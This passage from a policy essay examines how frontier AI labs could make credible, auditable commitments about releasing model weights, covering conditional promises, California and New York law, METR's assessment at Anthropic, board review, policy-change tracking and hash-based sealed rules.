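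Labs also object to moving alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic will slow its development only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. This is a serious objection to a pause in training but a much weaker one to a promise to withhold weights, because the lab can still sell access to the model and use it for research. Moving alone would put a lab at a disadvantage mainly under the other half of the rule, which would require a leading lab to publish a harmless model while its rivals kept theirs private.

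### Promises that cost nothing

Critics of frontier safety frameworks suspect that labs commit only to conditions they already expect to meet. If so, a framework is a way to avoid holding back any model. The suspicion is hard to dismiss because a lab knows more about its next model than outsiders do.

Suppose a lab promises to act on a test result, and failing the test would cost it $1 billion in lost business. The lab has seen early scores and puts the chance of failure at 2%, so the promise costs it $20 million on average. Outsiders who put the chance at 30% will give it credit for risking $300 million. A lab that wants credit without taking much risk will look for conditions where this gap is widest.

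A promise that the lab expects to keep still has some value because it binds the lab if the test brings a surprise or new managers take over. But outsiders should know which kind of promise they are getting. The lab could publish its estimate of the chance that its next model will fail. If it said 30% before each of ten reviews, and those estimates were honest, all ten models would pass only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). At two reviews a year, however, it would take five years to catch a lab overstating the risk this way.

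Another remedy is for a lab to promise to let people more cautious than itself make the decision. This could make the lab do something it would otherwise refuse to do, while a promise only to consult outside experts adds almost nothing, since a lab that wants their advice can ask for it anyway. Few labs would agree to give up the decision, and outsiders could learn something from their refusal.

### If the others do the same

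AI Lab Watch suggests a different kind of promise for measures that would burden a lab acting alone and are useful only if every lab takes them. Each lab would promise to act if assured that all other frontier labs will too, and would explain how it could get that assurance.

Suppose two labs each have a dangerous model. A lab that publishes its weights gains 3 in business. Once either lab publishes, both lose 4 from the attacks and the political reaction. A second release doesn't increase that loss, because attackers already have a substitute. The table shows one lab's result in each case, using invented numbers.

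| | The other lab withholds | The other lab publishes |
|---|---|---|
| This lab withholds | 0 | −4 |
| This lab publishes | −1 | −1 |

Each lab should withhold if it trusts the other to withhold, and publish if it expects the other to publish. If both publish, they end up worse off than if both had withheld. A conditional promise solves this problem, and a lab loses nothing by offering one, because it can still publish if its rival refuses. If publishing gained a lab 5, however, each lab would do better to publish whatever the other did, so the labs would need penalties as well as the promise.

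The condition can also be a loophole. "All other frontier labs" presumably includes the Chinese developers that make the strongest open models. A lab that is sure those developers will never sign can make the promise knowing it will never have to act on it. It would be better to name the labs whose participation is enough, or to measure what the public can already download. The specimen rule takes the second approach, so it adjusts to careless rivals even if they don't sign.

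Assurance is the harder part, because each lab would need to trust tests run inside the others. Antitrust law may also prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products. Governments could help with both problems. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the main Western labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Their statement was about the speed of development, not about releasing weights, but the same tools for checking on rivals could be used for both.

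### What the law requires

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as New York will from January 2027. The EU Code of Practice asks signatories to write one, but signing is voluntary. None of the three specifies whether a release should be open or closed.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
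| Framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | The same | Signatories send theirs to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary if necessary |
| Changes | Publish a justification within 30 days of a material change | Framework rules copied from California | Keep a changelog that explains how and why |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None of its own; the AI Act has separate fines |

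California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework and to update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026, after these duties took effect, and gave no reasons in its change log. Meta may have published a justification elsewhere, so the log alone does not show a breach.

Both states also require a report when a developer releases a new model, whether through an API or as a download. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what the report must contain, including the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A developer therefore has to describe what it released, but doesn't have to explain why it chose open or closed release. The EU Code comes a little closer to requiring that explanation, because it calls for signatories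 to consider how they will distribute a model when they choose its safeguards. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out.

The state laws could still help enforce a release rule that a lab adopted voluntarily. California can fine a large developer for not following its own framework, and New York will require such developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" theirs, in the words of Davis Polk. If a lab wrote into its framework that it would not publish a model above a certain score, breaking that promise could violate state law. A promise to publish harmless models would probably fall outside these laws, which concern catastrophic risk.

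The fines are small. Both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The laws may also give a lab's lawyers a reason to keep its framework vague, since a vague rule is hard to breach. New York could counter this because its Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

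Neither law is certain to last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a light national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These laws do not put an auditor inside a lab, but Anthropic invited METR in to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research from August to October 2026. An auditor of a release rule would need similar access, although this study did not cover a release decision.

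Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

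METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's concern was that the information could speed up other developers, which is fair given the subject. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. An auditor of a release rule should have at least these rights, and the lab should not be able to redact whether the model passed.

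In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but outsiders without METR's access could not have known how close the figure was to the threshold.

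METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

A difference between 1.97 and 2 cannot settle such a question. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This result crosses the threshold if a rule requires the top of the interval to stay below 2, but falls well short if the rule requires the bottom to rise above 2, so a lab has to say beforehand which bound its rule uses.

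METR seems willing to criticise the company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and a lab that dislikes an auditor's findings can stop giving it access.

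Access is not enough either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, also wants expert evaluators and repeatable tests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the redacted evidence, which would let someone other than the auditor read it. A regulator that could routinely read such evidence in confidence would probably get more cooperation.

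### A threshold met by expectation

When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for the pace of progress, it relied on a policy clause that applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner explains that including expectations lets a lab act sooner than if it waited for benchmark scores, which show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place.

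A lab can sensibly cancel a planned open-weights release because it expects the model to be dangerous, but it should not release the weights without testing just because it expects the model to be harmless.

Outsiders also cannot judge a forecast they have not seen. In the share prospectus that carried the announcement, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share. A lab that relies on a forecast should deposit it as a number with a date, so an auditor can later compare it with what happened.

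In its prospectus, Anthropic warned on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. The announcement followed on 10 November, but two days later Zinner could find no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which probably encouraged Anthropic to correct it promptly, but nobody has a comparable claim over a misleading safety policy.

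### Boards and early users

Zuckerberg proposed a check inside the company in his August essay. Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Directors can see evidence that a lab would redact from an outside report, and they stay on the board from one model to the next. They would be most useful if they approved the criteria before anyone knew the new model's scores and published the date of the vote.

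However, Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who obstruct him. Anthropic's structure has a similar weakness. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

A lab could also seek more opinions on whether a model is safe. *Proposal*, a forum post, suggests extending the early-access scheme that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview. A standing group of organisations would try each new model, and each would report publicly on whether it thought the model was safe yet. The lab would keep the final decision at first, but over time everyone could see whose warnings had been right. A commenter objected that early access gives more power to organisations that are already powerful. If the lab published the model's weights, this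 advantage would end. If it never published them, the group would have to lose its access after the review to end the advantage.

### Watching for silent edits

A lab can weaken a rule by changing a web page without telling anyone. This is easy to catch, because a program can save the page every day and mark what has changed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, does this for AI companies' policies. In early 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration. Few people would have known to ask about the removal without the watchdog. Anthropic said that it still stood by the commitments.

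Other groups collect the policy documents. AI Lab Watch set up a page listing labs' commitments, and METR maintains a list of frontier safety policies from companies including Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The policy archive AGORA has a copy of version 1.1 of Meta's framework, which Meta has since replaced. Outsiders can use these copies, like the archive of a trial registry, to check a lab's claims about what it previously committed to.

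Tracking a lab's policy takes work even when the lab announces every change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and by 8 July the company was on *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Tracking also covers only public text, so it can show that a lab kept its rule unchanged, but not that anybody at the lab followed it. Outsiders may need employees to report whether they did, and SB 53 extends whistleblower protections (Goodwin, 2025).

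### Proving that a secret rule existed

A lab may have good reasons to keep parts of its rule secret, such as the test questions or a detailed biology threshold that might show attackers where to focus.

A cryptographic hash lets a lab prove later what it wrote without revealing it now. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a different one. No one knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files that produce the same string. If the lab publishes the string in January and the file in September, anyone can then check that they match.

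Scientists once used anagrams for the same purpose. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters in 1676 and gave the solution two years later. But an anagram can have more than one solution. Kepler unscrambled Galileo's announcement about Saturn into a sentence about the moons of Mars. A good hash function avoids this problem.

The lab has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the only secret is a threshold between 1 and 100, a rival can hash all 100 versions and see which one matches the published hash. The lab also has to publish the hash somewhere it cannot backdate the entry, such as a newspaper or a register that someone else runs.

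A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A lab could deposit twenty rules, with thresholds at every five points from 5 to 100, and later reveal whichever one suits it. The revealed rule would be worthless as evidence even though its hash was genuine. To prevent this, the lab should name one register in advance and make one deposit per model, with a fixed date for opening it. An auditor should ignore deposits anywhere else and treat a failure to open the file as a breach.

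Alternatively, the lab could give the sealed text to an auditor or regulator, who could confirm that the rule is specific and doesn't contradict another sealed rule. No one could check this from a hash alone. But whoever holds the text has to keep it safe. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information.

A sealed rule also reassures nobody until it is opened, and customers cannot plan around it, so the lab should seal as little as possible.

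### A minimum arrangement

A lab could start with five steps, none of which needs a new law:

1. It publishes the release rule as part of its safety framework before it starts training the model that the rule covers. It deposits one hash for anything secret.
2. Its independent directors approve the rule and any amendment, and publish the date of each vote.
3. Outside testers score the model on the promised dates.
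4. An auditor with access like METR's checks the log of tests and the decision. The lab may redact evidence, but not the verdict or the fact that it redacted something.
5. An outside archive keeps every version of the rule.

The audit would be cheap. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 staff-weeks, so two audits of that size a year would occupy roughly one person full-time. The tests would cost more. If each of the 320 novices in the specimen rule's biology trial attended as many sessions as Hong and colleagues scheduled, they would spend about 50,000 hours in the laboratory. Paying them $25 an hour would cost $1.25 million per review, before equipment and staff. That is a lot for a small developer but little for Meta, which plans to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026. For a large lab, the main drawbacks are a possible delay of some months and the loss of freedom to change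 its mind quietly.

The weakest point of the arrangement is that the lab invites the testers and the auditor and can stop inviting them. California requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but not to hire any. A lab that expects its model to fail in September could withdraw from the arrangement in August and publish the weights the same week. The archive would show what the lab had done, and a state might fine it, but the published weights could not be recalled. A regulator with the power to delay a release until the audit was finished could prevent this, but that would give a government some control over which models the public may download.
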